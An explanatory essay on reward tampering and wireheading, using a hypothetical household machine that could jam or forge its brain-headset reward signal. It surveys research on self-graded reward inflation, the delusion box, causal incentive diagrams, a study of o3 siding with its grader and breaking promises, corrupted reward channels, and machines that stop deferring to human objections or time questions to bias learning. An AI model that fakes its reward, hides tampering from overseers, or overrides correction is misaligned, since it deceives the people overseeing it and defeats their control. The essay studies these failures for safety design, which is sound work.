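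The foresight premise can be weaker than it sounds, because a machine may stumble on an interference that raises its reward and repeat it without understanding why it works. Africa and Ting created the conditions for this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model did a task and graded its own answer. In one condition that grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an outside measure of quality. After 500 rounds of training on one-sentence news summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward had risen to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries, measured by overlap with reference summaries, was about 0.05. When the reward came from the outside measure, quality was about 0.20.

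Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since models whose grades had no effect on the reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55. Using the grade as the reward raised the inflation to about 0.92. On the easier task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones, it was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades but still learned to do arithmetic with 75% accuracy, so cheating did not always stop a model from learning the task. Faking was also unusually easy here, since a model only had to write a high number, while the household machine would first have to find a radio protocol.

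Africa and Ting also prove that faking beats honest work under three conditions. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a faking action that always produces a reading of 1 must be available in every state, and honest actions must earn at most r on average, where r is below 1. An agent that fakes for ever then gets the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that works honestly for one step and acts as well as possible afterwards gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). It therefore loses at least 1 − r, which is positive for any γ below 1. On this scale the household machine earns 0.7 for an honest hour, so it loses at least 0.3 for every hour it works honestly.

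The assumption that faking always works and always remains available is weak, because people can notice it. Suppose that after each faked hour the person has a probability d of discovering the trick and switching the machine off for the rest of the day, at 0 points an hour. If the machine maximises only that day's total, faking still beats the honest 4 points as long as d is below about 23%. If it plans much further ahead, with γ = 0.99, and discovery means permanent shutdown, faking is better only if d is below about 1.5%. The risk of discovery therefore restrains a far-sighted machine more than a short-sighted one, but it also gives the far-sighted machine more reason to prevent discovery.

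### Causal influence diagrams

A designer would like to know in advance which parts of a system the machine could gain by influencing. Everitt and colleagues study this with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a square is a decision by the machine, a diamond is a reward it tries to maximise, and a circle is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows something the machine knows when it decides.

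A simplified diagram for the household machine has two routes from its decision to its reward:

- machine's action → event → brain response → reading → reward
- machine's action → radio link → reading → reward

The designers want the machine to earn its reward by the route through the event, but nothing in its objective favours that route.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact test for whether an agent could change its reward by using its decision to influence some variable X while everything else went on as before. For the radio link, the test compares the machine's usual expected reward with its expected reward if the link were in the state that running the microwave would produce, but the machine otherwise behaved as usual. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the machine has what they call an instrumental control incentive on the link. They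 prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward.

Under the test, the machine has an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to that thing and on to the reward. The person may be happier on sunny days, so the machine would gain from controlling the weather, but the test finds no incentive because no arrow runs from its decision to the weather. There is also no incentive to change the colour of the headset's case, even if that might be easy, because no arrow runs from the colour to the reward.

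The test can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. The same diagram would describe a household where jamming works, one where the microwave is too far from the headset to disturb it, and one where the person approves of every hour, so that blocking and faking would add nothing. The theorem guarantees only that at least one system with those arrows has the incentive.

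A finding that the machine has no incentive to tamper is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the causal links, that the method does not measure how strong an incentive is, and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. A designer who drew this household would probably include the radio link but might not think of the microwave, and that omission would make the household look safer than it is.

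The test is also too coarse to separate good influence from bad. The designers want the machine to earn reward through the person's brain response, so any machine that works for the reward has an incentive to influence that response. It can do so by offering a well-timed walk or a glass of wine. To distinguish the two, the designers would have to split "brain response" into finer parts, such as the person's judgement and their blood alcohol, and decide which of these the machine may influence.

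### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a thought experiment about faking, in which everything an agent observes first passes through a device called the "delusion box". At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At first the program lets every observation through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs whatever the agent likes.

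Ring and Orseau then ask which kinds of agent would use the box. Their agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power and the ability to learn any computable environment, and differ only in what they maximise:

- A reinforcement learner maximises the reward signal among its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeker tries to reach a state that it recognises by its observations. It has the box produce the observations that count as success.
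- A predictor tries to guess its next observation correctly. It has the box output something monotonous.
- A knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can. It does not keep using the box, because observations that it wrote itself tell it nothing about the world outside.

The agent does not know at first that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau work out how confident the reinforcement learner must be that it does to prefer using it. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the world without a box gives the maximum reward. Using the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With the household machine's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1,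 r̄ is 0.7 and the threshold is about 77%.

That is an upper limit, and a machine with time to experiment needs much less confidence. Suppose it can try a forged message in the first hour and, if that fails, take a −1 and do honest work for the remaining nine. A successful forgery earns 10 points over the day and a failed one leaves 2.6, against 4 for honest work throughout. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 19%, as long as nobody punishes a failure.

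Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user, except that it stays clear-headed. It only has to falsify the part of its observations that contains the reward, while the goal-seeker and the predictor must replace their view of the world and so can no longer see it. The household machine would stay clear-headed too, because it watches the house through cameras and receives its reward separately, from the headset. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason not to corrupt them, because it needs the information. The household machine has no such reason to leave the headset messages alone, since it can forge every one and still see the plumber through its cameras.

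In the second stage of the thought experiment, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement learner with access to the box can get the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is then identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. A household machine that had perfected its forgeries would therefore still have a reason to act, because a person might find the transmitter or reset the machine.

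### Does training produce a machine that pursues reward?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner pursues reward by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training with rewards usually produces a system that pursues something else, which puts the first of the three premises in doubt.

Turner argues that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens what the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot works out that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because its past rewards strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and it was not thinking about the button when it earned them. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater",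 which makes the idea that a machine must crave it much less appealing.

Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people do not mainly care about that. Some theorems guarantee that a system will learn the reward-maximising policy, but he argues that their conditions, such as thorough exploration, do not hold in the real world. For example, a person who has never taken cocaine does not cross the world to get some, however rewarding it would be. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish can also foresee that pressing its own reward button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, so it has a reason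 not to press it.

This applies fairly well to the household machine. The −1 for a cancelled walk enters its learning update, but that number need not be among the machine's reasons for acting. After a month of training, the machine might keep walks from being cancelled and make tea at four without aiming at the reward.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the main objection in the first comment below the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so he expects training to favour reward-seeking over time. He thinks a learner would settle on the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that small but constant mismatches are enough to favour reward-seeking. For example, if people score a system's answers, the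 system can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what will impress them.

If a brain decoder makes systematic errors, such as mistaking concentration for disapproval, its output will sometimes differ from what the person feels. A machine that chooses its actions by predicting the decoder's output will then get more reward than one that chooses them by how the person feels.

Steven Byrnes, in the same discussion, took a position between the two. A system that has seen only a few examples in which reward and task went together might come to care about the task, the reward or both. If it cares about the task and is clever enough, it may avoid experiences that would make it care about reward. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "it won't necessarily try". This version seems the most defensible. It means the premise may be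 false, but a designer cannot rely on that.

Whether a machine seeks reward also depends on how it learns. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world. A machine that plans by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the highest seeks reward by design. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the debate, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The person asking wanted proofs, or at least experiments, to establish which algorithms this is true of.

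Africa and Ting trained their models with a policy-gradient method, the kind that Turner has in mind, and the models still learned to inflate their grades. This is consistent with Turner's view, because the models could write a high grade from the first round, and the reward strengthened the habit each time they did. He accepts that an AI that happens to press its own reward button early in training becomes more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it. By that reasoning, the household machine is most at risk of learning to tamper if it jams or forges a reading by accident while it is still learning. For example, if it often heats up lunch when the person is tired and cross, the microwave may jam the bad readings, and the machine may learn to run the microwave for that reason.

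Turner also noted that he had not yet analysed systems that begin as language models. This gap matters because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and grading before anyone trains it with rewards, so it may already have internal representations of reward that the later training could strengthen.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model. The snapshots came from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers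 then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A broader test used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Again, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Their response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

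The two-copy design improves on reading a model's stated reasoning, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. The result counts against the strong reading of Turner's essay, at least for language models trained as o3 was. It doesn't show that the models value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish a model that does from one that pleases the grader as a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification.

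That distinction may not matter much to a designer worried about the headset, since either machine would act on its beliefs about the decoder. But taking control of the grader requires more than doing what it rewards. In the household, the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues measured corresponds to serving the cake. To forge the headset's messages, the machine would also have to discover the radio link, learn its format and transmit a message that the receiver accepts.

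## Does it help to treat the signal as evidence about human values?

The household machine gains from blocking and faking because it tries to maximise the sum of the numbers it receives, wherever they come from. A value learner would instead use the readings as evidence of what the person values, and try to bring that about. It would have no reason to tamper with the readings, just as a parent checking a child for fever has no reason to cool the thermometer first.

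Everitt and Hutter trace value learning to Daniel Dewey, who proposed it in 2011. Dewey argued that a machine built to maximise reward will often conflict with people, who do not share that goal. His value learner assigns each of many candidate utility functions a probability of being the right one. The designers must specify what counts as evidence for one candidate over another, but they do not have to know which is right.

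A value learner must also judge plans by what it will know later. The forum post *value learners and wireheading*, which discusses Dewey's design, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not yet know where. The drone's present utility function rates all destinations equally, so finding out the address seems to have no benefit. The benefit appears only if the drone evaluates the plan with the utility function it will have afterwards.

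The post argues that this does not let the machine cheat by giving itself a future utility function that is easy to satisfy, because the update is an abstract process, not a physical one. The household machine could overwrite the file that stores its probabilities, but the correct probability of each candidate would still follow from the evidence. The machine would foresee that overwriting the file would only make its later self act on mistaken probabilities.

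### A worked example

Suppose the machine has planned an afternoon of gardening and gives a probability of 0.5 that the person approves. The decoder reports "approval" with probability 0.8 if the person approves and 0.2 if they do not, so a positive reading is four times as likely under approval. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the new belief after a positive reading:

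P(approves | positive) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If the machine forged the reading and knows it, the reading was certain to be positive whatever the person felt. Both probabilities are then 1, and the belief stays at 0.5. The same reasoning covers missing readings:

| What the machine observes | Probability if the person approves | Probability if they do not | Belief afterwards |
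|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine positive reading | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Genuine negative reading | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Positive reading that it forged | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No reading, because it jams every hour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No reading, because it deletes only negative ones | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A machine that deletes only the negative readings learns as much from each gap as it would have from the deleted reading. If the person takes the headset off to swim every Thursday, whatever their mood, the gap is not evidence about their values and the machine's belief doesn't change. A value learner therefore doesn't need a fixed score for missing readings, because it can take account of why each one is missing.

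The machine can discount a reading without being certain that it was forged. Suppose it finds a positive reading in its memory and thinks there is an even chance that one of its own radio tests produced the reading. The probability of that reading is then 0.9 if there was approval and 0.6 if there was not, so the machine's belief that there was approval rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

A value learner even has a reason to keep the headset working. Suppose the gardening plan is worth +1 if the person approves and −1 if they do not, and the machine could instead choose a safe plan worth 0. If the machine believes approval has a probability of 0.5, both plans have an expected value of 0. Now suppose it describes the gardening plan and takes a genuine reading before choosing. Half the time the reading is positive, which raises the probability of approval to 0.8 and the plan's expected value to 0.8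 − 0.2 = 0.6. Otherwise the machine picks the safe plan. The reading is therefore worth 0.3 on average. A forged reading is worth nothing because it carries no information about whether the person approves.

### How a value learner can fool itself

The example works because the machine uses the same knowledge to predict a reading and to interpret it. A real design could easily separate the two. The machine might learn from experience that its transmitter produces positive readings, but still interpret every reading with a rule that always uses 0.8 and 0.2, because the designers who wrote the rule never considered forgery. It then predicts that transmitting will raise its belief in approval from 0.5 to 0.8, and the estimated value of the gardening plan from 0 to 0.6, so it has a reason to transmit.

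Whatever the evidence, a coherent reasoner cannot expect its belief to rise on average. If it were certain that tomorrow's evidence would convince it, it would already have enough reason to be convinced today. Before a genuine reading, for example, the machine expects its belief to end at 0.8 half the time and at 0.2 half the time, which averages to its present belief of 0.5.

This conflict is the starting point for Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the hybrid in which a machine uses its reward to learn a utility function. In their model, a person with the true utility function u\* sees the state s of the world and has an inner reward u\*(s). The machine receives an observed reward r, which differs from the inner reward if the machine has tampered with the channel. The machine uses one set of beliefs, B, to predict which reward it will observe in each state, and another,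 C, to assign a probability to each candidate utility function, and so to each inner reward.

Without further restrictions, the machine evaluates an action a by averaging over the states it may reach, the rewards it may observe and the utility functions it may then believe in:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

Everitt and Hutter prove that this machine behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. After it observes reward r in state s, it keeps only the candidates that assign the value r to s. Their average value for s is therefore r, and the formula reduces to the expected reward. Calling the reward "evidence" doesn't change the machine's behaviour if it interprets a forged reward as it would a real one.

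They illustrate this with a chess program that is unsure whether it should win or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth +1. Under both, a neutral position is worth 0. If the program loses on purpose and forges a reward of +1, only the second function fits what it observes. By concluding that losing was the goal and valuing the plan at 1, the program in effect chooses the utility function that is easiest to satisfy.

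Their remedy is to restrict which actions the machine may consider. An action is "consistency preserving" if, in every state it may lead to, B and C give each reward the same probability. In the chess example, forging fails the test, because B gives a reward of +1 after losing a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3. Once the machine excludes such actions, its formula reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

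The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. The program now values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action because of the belief it would produce.

Everitt and Hutter's rule adapts a principle from Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) stresses that learning values differs from learning facts, because the machine already has values while it learns new ones. Its present values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. The rule blocks manipulation through the reward signal, but a machine can also steer the people who teach it.

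### What the rule assumes

The rule's main attraction is that the designers do not have to list the ways of tampering. They need only compare two probabilities inside the machine. But B and C must agree wherever the channel is intact, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this. If C underestimates how often the person enjoys gardening, the machine will expect more approvals than C allows for and reject gardening as though the approvals were faked.

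They suggest inferring C from a few states in which the designers know that the machine has not tampered. In a simulation with twenty states and ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. A plain reward maximiser always went to a state with a forged reward of 3, the maximum. The restricted machine recovered C accurately and, under most settings, the rule allowed only honest states. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works when the machine can move directly to any state and the designers already know which readings to trust. For the headset, the trusted states would be supervised calibration sessions, and learning a lifetime of preferences would take far more than two of them.

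The proof also covers only one action followed by one reward, whereas the household machine acts all day. It assumes that all tampering by the machine is deliberate, so it doesn't cover accidental jamming, which heating up lunch could cause.

The rule also allows some forgeries. Suppose the machine gives gardening a 50% chance of approval and replaces the headset's message with a coin toss. B and C then agree, since both give a positive reading a probability of 0.5. Under the rule, the machine expects neither gain nor loss from this, and it would afterwards treat the coin toss as evidence of what the person wants. Everitt and Hutter expect such cases to be rare because tampering takes effort and a modified signal cannot carry more information than the original.

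All of this concerns ideal Bayesian reasoners. In a later report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter warn against reading too much into such results for practical systems, because a neural network does not update its beliefs perfectly. They study ideal reasoners partly because an intelligent system has an incentive to become more like one. But a machine far from that ideal may predict its forgeries accurately and still fail to discount them as evidence.

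### Rewarding the machine's picture of the world

Another approach is to compute the machine's score from what it believes about the world, rather than from a sensor reading. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that the machine infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then calculate utility from that model. If the machine tapes a picture of a dry kitchen over its camera, a good model will include the picture covering the camera and a kitchen that is still wet. The utility depends on the kitchen, so the picture does not raise it.

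This was Hibbard's answer to the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. His later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, supports the idea by introspection. Hibbard finds that his make-believe models of the world play a very different role in his motivation from his model of the real one. People enjoy films without mistaking the happy ending for an improvement in their own lives, though they also seek out many pleasant illusions.

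Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal in their paper on reward tampering. They apply the reward function to the machine's "belief state", the summary a planning machine often keeps of its past observations and actions, such as a list of possible situations with a probability for each. In their grid world, the machine can add fake diamonds to its view, but if it tries to add a fifth, all the fake ones disappear. A machine that has to predict what it will see next therefore does better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are. The reward function can then use those beliefs to count real diamonds.

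The household machine has a similar reason to keep track of real annoyance. If it forges an "approval" after cancelling the walk, its cameras may still show the person slamming cupboard doors, and a model that ignored the annoyance would predict the afternoon badly. But Everitt and colleagues add that observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. If the annoyance shows only in the headset and the machine forges every headset message, nothing it observes will depend on the annoyance, so training a model to predict observations won't push it to represent the annoyance. Belief-based rewards therefore help least with the unspoken reactions that made a headset attractive.

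The reward function must also be able to read the beliefs. One version of the machine's model might store "90% approval, 10% disapproval" as (0.9, 0.1), and the next might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the old format would then reward the opposite behaviour. A machine that foresees this may try to keep its model from changing, even when the change would make it more accurate.

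Everitt and colleagues show that designers can remove this incentive by having the machine plan as if it would always use its current model. Their proof requires a fixed reward function and a predictive model that affects the world only through the machine's actions. It doesn't show that the reward function is good. If the function assigns the wrong reward to certain beliefs, the machine can gain by coming to hold them.

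A simpler proposal in the same paper gives the reward function the machine's full history of actions and observations. The function could then give no reward for an "approval" that arrived just after the machine had transmitted something. Everitt and colleagues prove that some such reward function avoids input tampering whenever there is a fixed way to do the task reliably. But the function in their proof rewards only one exact sequence of moves, and a designer who knew that sequence could program it directly.

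### When the machine does not know which readings are bad

A machine can usually detect that it has forged a reading, but it may not detect that wine distorts the reading or that the decoder misreads concentration as disapproval. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner in this position. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the learner observes. This function may differ from state to state. Corruption here includes forgery, faulty sensors and misjudged goals. In one example, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor.

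"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than one that knew the true rewards from the start. It proves that if the reward could be corrupted in any way at all, no learner can do well in every case. For any world, we can construct a mirror image in which a state with true reward x has 1 − x instead, and the corruption is changed so that the learner observes the same reward. The learner therefore behaves the same in both worlds. If it receives one reward an hour and earns 7 points of true reward over ten hours in one world, it earns 3 in the other. It follows that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

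In the mirror world of the household, the person hates every hour that the headset scores as good. That is far-fetched, but the readings don't rule it out. The robot in the shower has the same problem. It might distrust the high reward it gets there and bake cakes instead, but its observations alone don't rule out that the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

Designers therefore have to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues prove in the same 2017 paper that a learner can still fail badly, even one that treats rewards purely as evidence, when the number of corrupt states is limited, most states are fairly good, and the learner can go anywhere and stay there. With ten states, two of them corrupt, such a learner can settle permanently in a state worth 0.1 when another is worth 1, because the worse state looks best given its prior beliefs and no observation ever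 contradicts that choice. The result concerns the worst world consistent with the assumptions. A learner with sensible prior beliefs may do much better in a typical world, although a machine that searches for high readings tends to find the states where the readings are wrong.

### Judging one situation from another

The learner cannot correct its mistake because it observes the reward of each state only while it is in that state. For example, a person who has drunk two glasses of wine judges the afternoon while still affected by the wine. If the wine inflates the reading, the learner has no other reading of that state to check it against.

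Everitt and colleagues show how decoupled feedback, which lets a learner observe a state's reward from other states, can help it identify the true rewards. Suppose an afternoon with wine and one without are each scored 0 or 1, and readings are unreliable in at most one of the two situations. An ordinary learner sees a 1 for the afternoon with wine, read while the person is drunk, and a 0 for the other, read while they are sober. Either reading could be wrong, so the true scores might be 1 and 0, both 0 or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the person judges both afternoons while drunk and again while sober. If the two sets of scores match, they must be correct, because at least one set is reliable.

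If the drunk and sober judgements disagreed, the learner could not tell which was right and would need a third situation. If at most q situations give wrong readings, the learner can recover the true reward of a state by observing it from a situation known to be reliable, or from more than 2q situations. In the second case, at least q + 1 readings are right and agree with each other, so a majority vote gives the true reward. With one corrupt situation the learner needs three readings, and with two it needs five. Under these conditions, the average regret of a learner that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero over time.

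A headset could in principle supply such readings if the wearer looked at photographs of Tuesday afternoon on Wednesday morning. The 2017 paper favours sources of this kind, such as stories, which describe many situations wherever they are read, and occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor. It also considers learning from what a person does. If someone goes for a walk instead of waiting for the plumber, the choice is evidence about what both options lead to, not only about the present moment.

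The vote protects against occasional errors better than against deliberate faking. Two glasses of wine affect one afternoon's readings, but a hidden transmitter works every day and in every room, so the number of corrupt situations would exceed any useful q. A decoder that mistakes concentration for disapproval also makes that error everywhere. Everitt and colleagues think the limit on q is plausible for sensor faults that depend on where the machine is, but they accept that a person's systematic misjudgements need other assumptions.

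The paper suggests that the machine optimise less when it cannot compare readings. A "quantilising" agent chooses at random among the options that look good enough, instead of always taking the one that looks best. Suppose a hundred plans have readings above 0.9 and at most two of those readings are corrupt. If a corrupt reading is the highest, a maximiser always picks a plan with a corrupt reading, while a quantilising agent does so at most 2% of the time. The advantage shrinks if a more capable machine finds hundreds of ways to corrupt the reading.

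### Finding the person in the machine's model

The Bayesian example had a variable called "the person approves", but a machine that learns its own model of the world may have no variable with that label. It might represent the person as a pattern of positions, sounds and habits, and spread "approval" over thousands of numbers in a neural network. Hibbard acknowledged in his original proposal that designers must describe what they care about in advance, in terms that the machine can match to structures in its model. He therefore expected his method to work only for machines that people design to act in the physical world, not in arbitrary environments.

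It is also unclear what the description should say. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the usual concept of a preference is inadequate and that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values. He proposes defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates future reward. This definition would suit a machine that reads brains, but Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain computes such values at all. If they are right, even a better sensor will not find what the definition describes.

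An alternative is to infer values from how people reason. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a machine that sees only a small sample of what someone cares about can work out the rest, because values have a rational structure in which some follow from others. If a person values the walk because it is quiet, they probably also want a quiet hour indoors when it rains. A score for "walk" alone would not support that inference. The proposal explains how a machine could go beyond its readings, but the machine still has to attribute the first few values to the right thing.

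### The hard problem of wireheading

The alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The easy problem is that a machine which predicts its future reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Designers can remove the incentive by making the machine evaluate each plan with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function then scores poorly, because the machine still uses the current function to evaluate the results.

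The hard problem concerns what the present function refers to. If designers want the machine to do what the person likes, they have to define "how much the person likes the plan", and the machine can usually manipulate whatever they define it as. Suppose the household machine's utility is the amount of approval in the person's brain. It has no reason to forge the headset's messages, since that wouldn't add any approval to the brain, but it still has a reason to pour the wine, because wine can.

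Teaching by example does not avoid this problem. Demski imagines a machine that learns to build bridges from cases labelled "bridge" or "not a bridge". If it judges success by what its camera shows, it can succeed by playing a video of a bridge to the camera. Designers can label some such tricks as failures, but they would have to anticipate all of them. It seems better to let the machine first learn a model of the physical world and then learn which situations in that model count as bridge-building. Playing a video would then count as a failure because nobody has built a bridge.

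But another concept, "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building", fits the examples at least as well. It fits by definition, since people supplied the labels. Extra examples of failure cannot rule it out, because people label those too. A machine with this concept might try to obtain the labels instead of building bridges.

An imperfect decoder makes the wrong concept fit the labels better than the right one. Suppose the household machine learns from 500 labelled hours and assumes that a label matches the thing it measures 80% of the time. The person's real approval matches 400 of the labels, while the number stored in the machine's memory matches all 500. Each of the 100 mismatches multiplies by four the odds that the labels measure the stored number rather than real approval, so together they multiply those odds by 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Only a very strong prior belief that the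 labels are about the person could outweigh that, and the designers would have to state it in terms of the machine's own model.

Demski suggests asking people to judge the machine's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify invented cases, such as a bridge in a world with nobody to label it. In the household, the person could judge a pleasant afternoon with the headset in a drawer. Real approval and the stored number would differ in that case, so one judgement can show which of them the person values. But the machine would have to explain its hypotheses in terms that people understand, which is a large unsolved problem.

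He also discusses machines that choose each action by how much a person would approve of it, without planning to raise total approval. Such a machine would pour the wine only if the person approved of being given wine for that purpose. It still needs a trustworthy model of the person's judgement, and it may be less competitive than machines that plan ahead.

In Turner's view, rewards strengthen habits of thought and do not define a goal. If so, a machine could come to care about walks and dry kitchens directly, with no concept of approval in its objective, and good training could remove the need to solve the hard problem. But designers would have to check which values training had produced, and the models that Højmark and colleagues tested increasingly sided with their grader as training went on.

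Labels alone do not seem able to solve the hard problem, because they leave open whether they are about the person or the labelling. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares likewise treats learning values from labelled data as a source of open problems. Still, people learn what others want from limited evidence without mistaking the evidence for the goal. A child who learns to make a parent happy rarely decides that the aim was to make the parent say "good". This may be because people start with strong assumptions about other minds, and a machine might acquire similar assumptions by learning from human language. Those assumptions would favour the right concept but would not guarantee that the machine's goal uses it.

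### The problem of fully updated deference

Uncertainty about values was also supposed to make a machine accept correction. Suppose the gardening plan is again worth +1 if it suits the person's values and −1 if it does not, and the machine assigns probability p to the first case. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 2p − 1. If the person knows which case holds and can veto the plan, for a value of 0, asking has an expected value of p. At p = 0.8, asking is worth 0.8 and going ahead without asking is worth 0.6, so the machine asks.

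The advantage of letting the person decide shrinks as the machine learns. At p = 0.99 it is only 0.01, so any loss greater than that from interrupting the person outweighs it. If the person's decision is wrong 10% of the time, letting them decide is worth p − 0.1, and the machine does better by going ahead once p exceeds 0.9. At p = 0.95, an objection lowers p only to about 0.68, which is still above 0.5, so the machine goes ahead despite the objection.

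Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine deferred to the person because they had information it lacked, and it loses that reason once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them. A headset would speed this up, since each reading leaves the machine with less to learn. After that, the machine would have little reason to obey the signal, even though it would have no reason to fake it.

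One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way. If the machine's estimate of what a person values is more accurate than the person's own judgement at that moment, overruling a mistake may serve them well, as when a friend takes the car keys from someone who is drunk. But this works only if the machine has learned the right values. If its concept of approval was wrong from the start, it becomes just as confident in the wrong conclusion and uses the same faulty concept to interpret every protest.

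Another reply is to keep the machine uncertain about its own concepts. Suppose it assigns a 2% probability to its whole picture of the person's values being wrong. It expects an objection with probability 0.1 if the picture is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. One objection raises the 2% to about 14%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 57%. Persistent protest can therefore stop even a confident machine if it started with some doubt. If it had assigned zero probability to being wrong, no number of objections would change that estimate.

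This reply seems sound, but only if the designers make the machine uncertain about whether the stored number measures what the person prefers. A machine may be unsure whether the person prefers gardening or walking and still be certain that the stored number is what "prefers" means. To cover errors they have not thought of, designers could make the machine accept correction for a reason that doesn't depend on what it expects to learn from the person.

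## Can a machine be kept from steering what it is taught?

A machine can bias what it learns without blocking or faking any readings, by choosing when to ask. Suppose the household machine has to find out whether the person minds having dinner delivered instead of cooked. The person approves of the idea 90% of the time in a good mood and 40% of the time in a bad one. If they spend equal time in each mood, asking at random times would find 65% approval on average. A machine that asks only after good news has put the person in a good mood would find 90%, even though each reading shows what the person felt at that moment.

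The machine gains because delivered dinners are easier to get right than cooked ones. If it earns reward for doing what it has learned the person wants, it does better when it learns that they want something easy. A value learner with a good model of moods would correct for the timing of the question, just as it would for deleted readings. A simpler learner may use a fixed rule, such as averaging the answers, that ignores why the question was asked at that time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to machines that learn a reward function while maximising it, because the person's feedback then becomes something to optimise.

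Designers could ask the questions at random times. The machine could then no longer choose the timing, but it would still decide what the person had been doing just before each question. Other proposals change what the machine stands to gain.

### Judging plans by today's reward function

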